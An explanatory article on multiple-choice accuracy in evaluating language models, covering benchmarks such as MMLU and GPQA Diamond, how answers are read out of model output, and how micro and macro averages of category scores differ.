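# Accuracy in multiple-choice evaluation of generative models: what overall and per-category scores show and where they mislead

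## What multiple-choice accuracy is and why it became the main score

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or sound. Language models, which write text, assign a probability to each possible next fragment, choose one, and repeat. They will answer nearly any question, rightly or wrongly, so developers and prospective users need to measure how often the answers are right. In the early 2020s, the standard measure became accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option from a list.

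*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical question from high-school mathematics: How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The question and its options together make one item. The answer key for this item is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. The other three options are distractors, which are supposed to be wrong but tempting. For example, someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count the first number would choose 75.

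A model that picks B gets a mark of 1. A model that picks anything else gets 0, and 75 earns no more credit than 22. Accuracy is the mean of these marks. For a benchmark (a fixed set of items) with n items, where mᵢ is the mark on item i:

overall accuracy = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

For one category c, such as a school subject, that contains k of those items:

accuracy in c = (sum of mᵢ over the items in c) / k

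A model that gets 62 of 100 algebra items right has an algebra accuracy of 62%. The overall formula above weights every item equally. Some evaluators weight every category equally instead, which can give a different overall score.

### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

Most of the evidence about multiple-choice accuracy comes from a few benchmarks. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, and each question has four options. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Their paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released test set has 14,042, according to the *MMLU* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. The number of questions per subject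 ranges from 100 in abstract algebra and several others to 1,534 in professional law.

An MMLU category mostly reflects where its questions came from and the level of the exam or course. The professional psychology questions, for instance, draw on practice questions for psychologists' licensing exam, while the high-school psychology questions are like those on the Advanced Placement exam. The 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM and "other". The "other" group holds subjects that fit none of the first three or for which thousands of free questions did not exist. The subjects are grouped more by academic field than by skill, so formal logic is in the humanities and econometrics is in the social sciences. Anatomy is in STEM, but college medicine is in "other".

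MMLU was hard when it came out. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, where random choice would give 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly using educated guesses for exams where they had no data.

By the first half of 2024, the leading models were all scoring 86% to 87% on MMLU. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attributed this to faulty questions, questions that required too little reasoning, and too few distractors (wrong options), which might let a model find the right answer through a shortcut. To build a harder test, they first ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added problems from a STEM website and two existing science and mathematics datasets, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors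 to bring each item up to ten options. Expert reviewers deleted any distractors that were actually correct, so only 83% of the final 12,032 items have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

MMLU-Pro merges MMLU's subjects into 14 categories and adds new problems to them. The harder test spread models' scores further apart. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, for example, were about one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro.

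GPQA Diamond is much smaller, with 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, where "Google-proof" means that the answer is hard to find with a web search. According to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, a question from the full set of 448 qualified for Diamond only if both experts who tried it got it right and most non-experts got it wrong. Each question has a domain label, and Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations, lets a user run only the biology, chemistry or physics questions.

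People often quote human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts alongside GPQA Diamond. The 65% presumably comes from a wider set of questions or from other experts, because Diamond includes only questions that the experts who vetted them answered correctly. Models have scored well above 65%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%.

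### Why evaluators chose multiple choice

Multiple-choice testing is much older than language models. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces it to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914 as an efficient way to measure comprehension. The US Army used the format at scale in 1917. Hand marking limited its use until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on marking machines, after which it spread through schools and admissions tests. Early AI researchers borrowed human exams partly because the questions already existed.

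Hendrycks and colleagues chose a "simple-to-evaluate" test because, although some researchers wanted to evaluate models on the text they generate, such text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate and lacks a standard metric". Defenders of the format still make similar arguments. Grading is objective because nobody has to judge the quality of an essay. It is also cheap, since a few lines of code can mark 14,042 answer letters, whereas Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three language models to grade the reports and spreadsheets in its test of office work. Models are also easy to compare because each gets a percentage score on the same items.

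The marking is objective, but writing the answer key takes judgement, and keys contain mistakes. In their expert review, Wang and colleagues found 350 incorrect answers among the questions taken from MMLU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% for MMLU's mathematics to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GSM8K takes short written answers, so removing the answer options from a test does not prevent such errors.

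Reproducibility is the claim with the most data behind it, and the data are mixed. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) reran MMLU on 25 models with HELM, Stanford's open evaluation framework, using standard prompts where possible. For 18 models, their scores were within two points of those the developers had published. The other seven scores were all lower than the published ones, by 2.2 to 5.0 points.

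Differences in method explain at least some of this sort of gap. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using an elaborate prompting technique, and compared it with GPT-4's score under the ordinary method, in which the model first sees five solved examples. Gemini Ultra got 83.7% under the ordinary method. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic announced 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 16 runs by the research group Epoch AI averaged 55%. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not say which, because developers often don't publish them. Anyone can reproduce the marking, but reproducing the score also requires the same prompt, settings and model version.

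Despite this, the format became dominant. Balepur and colleagues, who want to reform it, found that multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

Multiple-choice accuracy has since become less common as a way to compare the most capable models. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026. In September it also dropped GPQA Diamond, which it called "exceptional" but "saturated" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), meaning that top models had run out of room to improve. Version 5 of the index, from October, combines nine tests, and the firm's methodology page lists none of them as multiple choice. The format survives in more specialised evaluations. For example, Artificial Analysis's index of how well models make decisions includes multiple-choice questions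 with an option to decline and a check that an answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

Evaluators still use accuracy to score tests that have no answer options. One of the nine tests, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 very hard academic questions, half labelled reasoning and half knowledge, to which models write their own answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so the whole difference came from knowledge, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. Evaluators report accuracy by category because overall figures do not show where models differ.

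### F1, string match and calibration

Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to confuse with other scores in the same tables, because many benchmarks call for a short written answer instead. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) includes both types: its questions about stories and its Google search queries take short answers, while MMLU and a set of elementary science questions are multiple choice.

Suppose the reference answer to a history question is "Treaty of Westphalia" and the model writes "Treaty of Westphalia in 1648". Exact string match gives 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Three of the model's five words appear in the reference, so precision is 3/5, and all three reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1), or 0.75. A grader that goes by meaning, such as the language model that Artificial Analysis uses to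 check open answers, would probably accept the answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this choice between scoring methods, because once the model has settled on a letter, the grader only has to check whether it matches the key.

Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and each of the others less gets the same mark as one that gives it 0.99, and a confident wrong answer lowers accuracy as much as a wrong guess. Hendrycks and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration on MMLU and found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. On one item, about the number of chromosomes in human body cells, it chose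 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the correct answer was 46 (23 pairs).

### Why there is no precision or recall for option B

Precision and recall are also used in classification, where each class has a fixed meaning. For a spam filter, precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter flags. People sometimes apply these measures to multiple choice by treating A, B, C and D as classes, but the letters have no fixed meaning across items. "B" is 76 in the counting item above and something unrelated in the next item. According to EvalScope's *GPQA-Diamond* documentation, the toolkit shuffles the options at random during evaluation, so the right answer to the same question can be A in one run and D in another.

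Suppose four items have the keys A, A, B, B, and a model answers A every time. It gets two right, so its accuracy is 50%. Its precision for A is also 50%, and its recall is 100% for A and zero for B. If the first two options in the last two items are swapped and the model still picks the same option text, the keys become A, A, A, A and the model's answers become A, A, B, B. Precision for A rises to 100% and recall for A falls to 50%, but accuracy stays at 50% because the model gets the same two items right.

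If the model answers every item, pooling the letters gives precision, recall and F1 scores that all equal accuracy, because each error is one false positive (for the letter it chose) and one false negative (for the letter in the key). Per-letter figures can reveal whether the model favours one position in the list, but not whether it is good at chemistry. Chemistry is a label on the item, not something the model predicts, so chemistry performance is measured by the share of chemistry items the model gets right.

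### From text to score

When a model answers a test item in MMLU's high-school mathematics subject, it produces text, perhaps some working and then a line with a letter. A readout, the rule that turns text or probabilities into one chosen option, picks out the letter. Comparing the letter with the key gives the mark. The subject has 270 items, so the mark is worth about 0.37 of a percentage point in the subject mean. In the overall mean, it is worth 0.007 of a point if all items count equally.

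An error can enter at each of these steps. The text depends on the prompt, as Gemini Ultra's two scores show. The readout can miss an answer, as happened when Claude 3 replied in full sentences instead of the single letter that Mai and Liang's method required, until they added an instruction. The mark is wrong wherever the answer key is wrong. The category mean depends on which questions are in the category, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores on MMLU-Pro largely to the new multi-step problems they had added there. The overall mean depends on which categories it includes. Stanford's two HELM leaderboards both publish an "MMLU" score, one from all 57 subjects and the other from five, and the scores often differ for the same model.

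## How a model's output becomes a correct or incorrect mark

A language model produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and, if it keeps generating, a stretch of text. The readout converts this output into one of the listed options, which can be done in several ways. Evaluators who use different readouts can therefore report different accuracies for the same model, items and answer key.

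### Reading probabilities

The original MMLU code ends its prompt with "Answer:" and compares the probabilities of four possible next tokens: A, B, C and D. Take the item about how many numbers there are from 25 to 100, where the correct answer is B (76) and the tempting mistake is A (75). Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.20, and C and D 0.05 each. The code picks A, so the mark is 0. It ignores the other 0.40, which falls on tokens that aren't option letters, even if one of those tokens has a probability of 0.35 and is what the model would write.

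Another readout scores the full text of each option. The model gives each token of the option a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it, and the readout adds up the logarithms:

log P(option | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The model's answer is the option with the highest total log-probability. Each token adds a negative log-probability, so longer options tend to get lower totals. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual corrections. One divides the total by the number of tokens. Another divides it by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens. A third subtracts the log-probability the option would have without the question, so that an option doesn't score higher just for being a common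 phrase.

Correcting for the length of the options can change the mark. One MMLU item asks how glucose gets into muscle cells. Suppose the wrong option, "via hexokinase", has four tokens and a total log-probability of −6, while the right one, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", has eight tokens and a total of −8. Hexokinase has the higher total, so the model is marked incorrect. If each total is divided by the number of tokens, the scores are −1.5 for hexokinase and −1.0 for GLUT4, so the model is marked correct.

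With full-text scoring, the evaluator must also decide whether to list the options in the prompt. In the "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores each option as a possible continuation. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both cloze and letter scoring as common.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) reads the model's probabilities because there is then no reply to search for an answer and the result is the same every time, whereas generated text can vary from run to run. But the letter method records the answer before the model has done any reasoning, so it doesn't suit models that reason in writing first. Many companies also don't reveal token probabilities to outside users, which is why Mai and Liang had models generate their letters.

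### Reading text

The strictest text readout accepts only a single letter. If models may write more, the evaluator has to find the answer in the reply, often with fixed patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. These patterns are easy to get slightly wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five that its code tries in order. The first, as printed, matches "answer", then a colon or space, then any letter, so in "The answer is B" it would pick up the "i" of "is". The patterns are only a backup in that paper, because a language model also reads each reply and its result takes priority.

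A language model can be used as an answer extractor. It receives the reply, usually with the question and options, and returns a letter. The instructions in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) tell the extractor not to answer the question itself or consider which answer is correct, and to return "NO_ANSWER" if the reply contains no clear choice.

Suppose the model from the counting example writes, "At first glance the answer is A, because 100 − 25 = 75. But the list includes both 25 and 100, so it has 76 numbers."

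| Readout | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities, before the reply | A (0.30, against 0.20 for B) | 0 |
| Whole reply must be one letter | No match | 0 |
| Pattern: "Answer:" and a letter | Nothing | 0, or left out |
| Pattern: "the answer is" and a letter | A | 0 |
| Language model looking for the final answer | 76, so B | 1 |

The model reached the right number, but only one of the five readouts marks it correct. A readout can also mark a wrong answer correct, as the fourth would have if the reply had started with "the answer is B" and then settled on 75.

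When a readout finds no answer in a reply, the evaluator can count the item as wrong or leave it out of the total. Some of these replies are refusals, and how to score a refusal is a separate question. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), which audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models, found that the choice can change a score greatly. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 got 66.1% of the items with a readable answer right, but only 24.7% of all items.

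They also found a benchmark that limited replies to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as replies, read stray letters from A to D in some of them as answers, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

### Three versions of MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran three implementations of MMLU on eight models to find out why. According to *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM took the model's most probable next token as its answer, so any token other than the correct letter was marked wrong.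 The January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of full answers, meaning the letter plus the option's text.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B scored about four points higher than LLaMA-65B under the Harness, but seven or eight points lower under the other two. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, scored close to the chance level of 0.25 when it had to choose a letter, but clearly above chance when the readout scored full answers.

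The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.5 points for all eight models, even though one read probabilities and the other read text. This is probably because all three implementations put five solved examples in the prompt, which makes a letter the natural next token. The gap between scoring letters and scoring full answers was larger, but the scoring method may not explain all of that gap because the prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject.

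The Harness developers then changed their MMLU code to match the original, so "MMLU, run with the LM Evaluation Harness" can mean either of two quite different scores, depending on the version.

### Showing the options or scoring them separately

Cloze scoring is poorly suited to questions that ask for a comparison, because the prompt doesn't include the options to compare. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", with "puppy" as an option. That answer is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse.

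ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, has an Easy part and a Challenge part. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions and estimated that 21% of Easy and 31% of Challenge are hard to answer without seeing the other options. When the prompt listed the options, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on Challenge rose from 64% to 93%. The gap between Easy and Challenge shrank by up to a factor of six. Much of Challenge's apparent difficulty therefore came from the scoring method.

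Developers had been switching methods without saying so. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann tested both models with each method and inferred that Meta had used the one whose result came closest to the published figure. Llama 2's score matched separate scoring, and Llama 3's matched scoring with the options shown together. When both models were scored the same way, Llama 3 led by 6.8 points with the options separate and 11.7 with them together, so most of the published gain came from the change of method.

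Scoring each option separately also distorted comparisons with people. On SIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, humans saw all the options, but models were scored on each one separately. Strong models scored about 30% below humans this way, and researchers had cited the gap as a sign that models lacked social intelligence. When models also saw all the options, the best scored about 5% below humans.

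Borchmann still recommends separate scoring for fill-in-the-gap tests, where the task is to judge how well a piece of text fits, and sees no reason to abandon it for plain yes-or-no questions. When the options are shown together, their order can affect the model's choice. The model must also connect a letter with an option, which some models can't do. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's score on ARC Challenge rose from 50.1% to 72.4% when it saw lettered options, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. On ARC Easy, GPT-NeoX-20B dropped from 72.4% to 26.5%, so a letter test alone would have shown almost none of its knowledge of grade-school science.

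### How well readouts agree with people

Researchers can check a readout by having people read the same replies and record which option the model chose. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected 5,700-item subset of MMLU. Four annotators labelled 1,000 replies with a letter or "no valid answer", and all four read the same 200 so that the researchers could compare their labels.

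Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two readers agree on a share p of the replies and would agree on a share q by chance, kappa is (p − q) / (1 − q). The table multiplies kappa by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers, and the version here has 8 billion parameters.

| Readout | No format instruction | Reason first | Fixed answer format | Five solved examples |
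|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Fixed patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods for reading a model's answer work well when the format is fixed. They are less accurate when models write freely, while people reading the same replies are almost as accurate as before. Accuracy drops most for letter probabilities when there is no format instruction, presumably because the first token of a free reply is often not an answer.

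How answers are extracted affects what researchers conclude about prompts. When fixed patterns extracted the answers, asking models to reason first appeared to make almost no difference. They averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, so reasoning appeared to help by more than two points. The fixed patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of those in the fixed format.

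The effect also depends on the subject. In STEM, the patterns missed 11.3% of the replies with reasoning, about twice the 5.3% they missed in the humanities. Molfese and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised STEM accuracy by 1.3 points when the patterns extracted the answers and by 3.6 points when xFinder did. In the humanities, accuracy fell by 2.1 points with the patterns and did not change with xFinder. An evaluator who used only the patterns would have wrongly concluded that reasoning harms humanities answers, because the patterns missed some of those answers.

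xFinder makes mistakes of its own, especially when a reply contradicts itself. In one case, a model wrote that most Venus figurines came from Europe and then gave its answer as "B. Africa". Annotators called such replies invalid, but xFinder tended to pick a letter anyway. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. It flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 that argued for several answers.

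The extractor xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. The researchers wrote ambiguous replies that contained no single answer, and for one version of these replies, xFinder still chose an option 58.9% of the time. Of those choices, 68.2% matched the key, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. When this happens, the model being evaluated can get credit for the extractor's knowledge.

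### Larger and newer models

Molfese and colleagues left out models above 8 billion parameters because of cost, but expected larger ones to behave similarly. The problem would disappear with size if larger models followed instructions perfectly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They then compared the results of pattern matching with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time.

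Larger models didn't reliably lose less accuracy. The pattern lowered Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice accuracy by 23.8 points and dropped it almost 18 places in the ranking of 36, while the smaller Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points. In the Llama 3 family, however, the 8B model lost 23.3 points and the 70B model only 1.1. Gemma 3 models of every size lost almost nothing.

The Qwen-3 32B model mostly followed the instructions. Only half a point of its loss came from replies where the extraction pattern found no answer. The rest came from the next step, which required the extracted text to match the key exactly, so extra formatting around an answer could make the match fail. Scoring can therefore be unreliable even when few answers are missing.

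Berriche and colleagues, whose study included more recent models, applied three marking rules to the same saved replies on one cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 90% and 92% under all three. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, often gave the right letter and then kept writing, so it scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

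They also compared letter probabilities with generated text for the eight models that allow both methods. The median gap on the same benchmark was 2.8 points, but two models had much larger gaps, in opposite directions. Gemma 4 scored 86.6% from letter probabilities and 45.7% from generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Neither method consistently gives higher scores, so no general correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

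Answer extraction can fail on strong models too. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of what happens when prompts or replies are compressed, reports that the extractor found an answer in only 3.7% of Claude Sonnet's replies to one set of common-sense questions. Sonnet's measured accuracy rose by five points with more compression, but only because the extractor worked better on shorter replies. A change in accuracy between two prompts means little unless the extractor finds answers about equally often under both.

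### When the likely reply is not one of the options

A probability readout always produces an answer, which can hide the fact that the model was unlikely to answer with any of the letters. In the counting example, the four letters have a total probability of 0.60. If that total were 0.0006, with the same proportions, the readout would still pick A and the score would be the same.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They gave models a multiple-choice item and a short note about its source passage, and asked them to forecast how many out of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly. The allowed answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted item included its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and several models began by following that instruction. In one example, the five numbers had a total probability of about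 five trillionths. The readout rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and produced a normal-looking forecast.

These forecasts were no better than chance. The researchers measured how often a forecast was higher for an item that a reader model got right than for one it got wrong. The average over three Qwen3 models was 0.493, where chance is 0.5. The researchers then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, where the readout was taken. The result rose to 0.615, but the models were still poor forecasters, with a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

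Guo and colleagues recommend checking the "option mass", the total probability of the options' first tokens, and what the model would write if allowed to continue. They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning, but a low value doesn't always make the comparison between options uninformative. In another test, the words "True" and "False" had a tiny share of the probability, yet comparing them still predicted better than chance whether a model's answer was right. The options' first tokens must also differ. For some models, every option begins with the same token, such as a space, so first-token probabilities can't be used to distinguish them.

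The experiments were about forecasts and confidence, so they don't show that published MMLU scores are wrong. MMLU's five solved examples make a letter likely to come next. The risk that a model puts little probability on the option letters is greater when the prompt is unusual or has no examples. Outsiders can't check that probability if the model's developer keeps token probabilities private.

### What a shared harness can fix

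One remedy is for everyone to use the same harness, with published prompts and code. Hugging Face reached this conclusion after its 2023 comparison, and HELM applied it when it reran MMLU. The rerun changed how some models compared. Claude 2.1's published score was 0.9 points higher than Mixtral 8x22B's, but its HELM score was 4.3 points lower.

All eight closed models in Mai and Liang's table scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open ones scored higher. Developers of closed models may have picked prompts that suited their models. HELM's format, a series of solved examples for the model to continue, may also have been a poor fit for models trained mainly to chat. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, which points to the second explanation, but the scores can't show which explanation is right.

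HELM couldn't treat every model identically, and the exceptions it made improved the test's fairness. Claude 3 got the extra instruction, and Claude 2 needed a different layout because Anthropic's service rejected prompts that weren't formatted as a conversation.

Berriche and colleagues also built a harness, which used a language model to extract answers. Nine of the ten models ranked at least three places higher or lower on at least one benchmark than they did with the benchmark's own code. They present the harness as a way to find problems and don't claim that its settings are right for every purpose. They list settings that have more than one defensible choice, including how to extract answers, what to do with unreadable ones, and whether to use probabilities or text.

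A harness can make scores comparable by testing models the same way, but comparable scores may not be valid, meaning they may not measure what people take them to measure, such as knowledge of chemistry. The January 2023 Harness tested LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B with the same code and items, so their scores were comparable. Falcon scored higher on it, but LLaMA scored well ahead on the two letter-based readouts. More careful standardisation wouldn't have shown which ranking better reflected what the models knew.

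Which readout is valid depends on what the score is used to claim. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in a full sentence. If a company plans to feed the model's answers into software that accepts only a letter, a strict readout should mark that answer wrong. The answer should be marked correct if the claim is that the model knows cybersecurity. None of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited was meant to test whether models follow a format, yet several of the benchmarks' scores depended heavily on it when the original code was used.

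## How category scores are combined into overall accuracy

Once every item has a mark, the evaluator has to decide how much each category counts towards the figure for the whole benchmark. Whatever the decision, the result is a weighted sum:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K

Here a₁ to a_K are the accuracies in the K categories. The weights w₁ to w_K are zero or more and add up to 1.

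### Micro, macro and group averages

The micro average weights each category's accuracy by the category's share of the items, so a category c with n_c of the N items has weight n_c / N. A category's accuracy times its number of items is its number of correct answers, so the micro average equals the total number of correct answers divided by N. An evaluator can compute it without knowing which item belongs to which category.

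The macro average gives every category a weight of 1/K, whether it has 100 items or 1,500.

To compute a group average, the evaluator first averages within groups of categories, such as MMLU's humanities or STEM subjects, and then takes the unweighted mean of the group scores. The average within each group can weight either items or categories equally.

Some recent benchmarks average scores at several levels. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can work on the internal weights of a neural network, averages a model's runs to get a task score, the tasks to get a track score, and the five tracks to get a "macro score". *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for models of DNA, uses "micro" for the plain average over tasks, which counts tasks equally rather than items. Readers can therefore tell how a "micro" or "macro" score is weighted only if the evaluator also names the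 unit being averaged.

On MMLU, the choice of rule changes the weights a lot because the subjects vary in size. By EvalScope's count, professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 items, ten subjects have 100 each, and the mean is 246 per subject. The table shows the weights of two subjects in the overall score under different rules. The last row is for Stanford's HELM Lite leaderboard, which uses only five of the subjects.

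| Rule | Professional law | Abstract algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: all items equal | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Macro: all 57 subjects equal | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Four groups equal, items equal within each | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Four groups equal, subjects equal within each | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| HELM Lite's five subjects | 0 | about 20% |

Professional law has 15 times the weight of abstract algebra in the micro average, but the two have equal weight in the macro average. The five largest subjects (professional law, moral scenarios, miscellaneous, professional psychology and high-school psychology) make up 31% of the micro average and 9% of the macro average. Only 16 subjects are larger than the mean subject size, so the other 41 lose weight when an evaluator switches from macro to micro.

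### When the two averages disagree

Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 law items and 100 algebra items, and two models score as follows.

| | Law | Algebra | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 61.9% | 75% |
| Model B | 64% | 60% | 63.8% | 62% |

B gets 60 more law items right than A (960 against 900), and A gets 30 more algebra items right than B (90 against 60), so B leads on the micro average. A leads on the macro average, which weights the two categories equally, because its 30-point lead in algebra is larger than B's 4-point lead in law. B leads only when law has more than about 88% of the weight. In the micro average law has 94%, its share of the items.

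A short derivation shows what the gap between the two averages depends on. Write mean(x) for the plain mean of x over the K categories. Then:

macro = mean(a)

micro = (n₁a₁ + … + n_K a_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K) = mean(na) / mean(n)

The covariance of size and accuracy, which is positive when larger categories tend to have higher accuracy, is:

cov(n, a) = mean(na) − mean(n) × mean(a)

Dividing both sides by mean(n) turns the right-hand side into the micro average minus the macro average:

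micro − macro = cov(n, a) / mean(n)

For model A, the mean category size is 800 items and the mean category accuracy is 75%. Law has 700 more items than the mean and its accuracy is 15 points lower, while algebra has 700 fewer items and its accuracy is 15 points higher. The covariance of size and accuracy is −700 × 15 = −10,500. Dividing by 800 gives −13.1 points, which is the difference between the accuracy over all items, 61.9%, and the mean category accuracy, 75%. For model B, the same calculation gives +1.75 points.

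The gap between the micro and macro averages is zero if all the categories are the same size, if the model is equally accurate in all of them, or if size and accuracy have no linear relationship. It equals the product of three numbers: the correlation between size and accuracy, the standard deviation of the accuracies, and the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. For MMLU, whose subject sizes have a standard deviation of 234 items, the last number is 0.95. If a model's subject accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of −0.1 with size, its micro average would be about 1.4 points below its macro average.

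The macro and micro averages can differ more for a model whose scores vary widely across categories. On *GENEB*, switching between the two changed the 40 models' scores by only 0.009 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and left their order almost unchanged. But Evo-1-131K, a model trained only on prokaryotes (organisms such as bacteria), scored 0.044 lower on the macro average than on the micro average.

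### What evaluators report

Evaluators have no common convention. According to its *Groups & Benchmarks* page, the LM Evaluation Harness uses micro averaging by default, which is like joining all the subjects into one dataset. Users can change one setting to get a macro average instead. The default has a large effect when the combined benchmarks differ greatly in size. In a group made up of MMLU and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, for example, GPQA Diamond would make up 1.4% of the score.

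Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard ran the same harness but reported a macro average. The harness version it used gave no combined MMLU score, so the leaderboard's staff computed one in their own code. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, a user, ykoreeda (2023), wrote that a macro average of the harness's subject scores did not match the leaderboard's figure. The staff replied that the displayed score was "simply the average of all MMLU sub-scores" and asked which model the user meant. The thread ends there, with the mismatch unexplained.

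Meta published both averages for its Llama 3.1 models. The macro averages for the pre-trained models, the versions before any training to follow instructions, are in the model card. The micro averages are in a separate document, *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*.

| Llama 3.1, pre-trained | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, macro | 37.1 | 53.8 | 61.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, micro | 35.6 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
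| MMLU, macro | 66.7 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| MMLU, micro | 65.6 | 79.0 | 85.4 |

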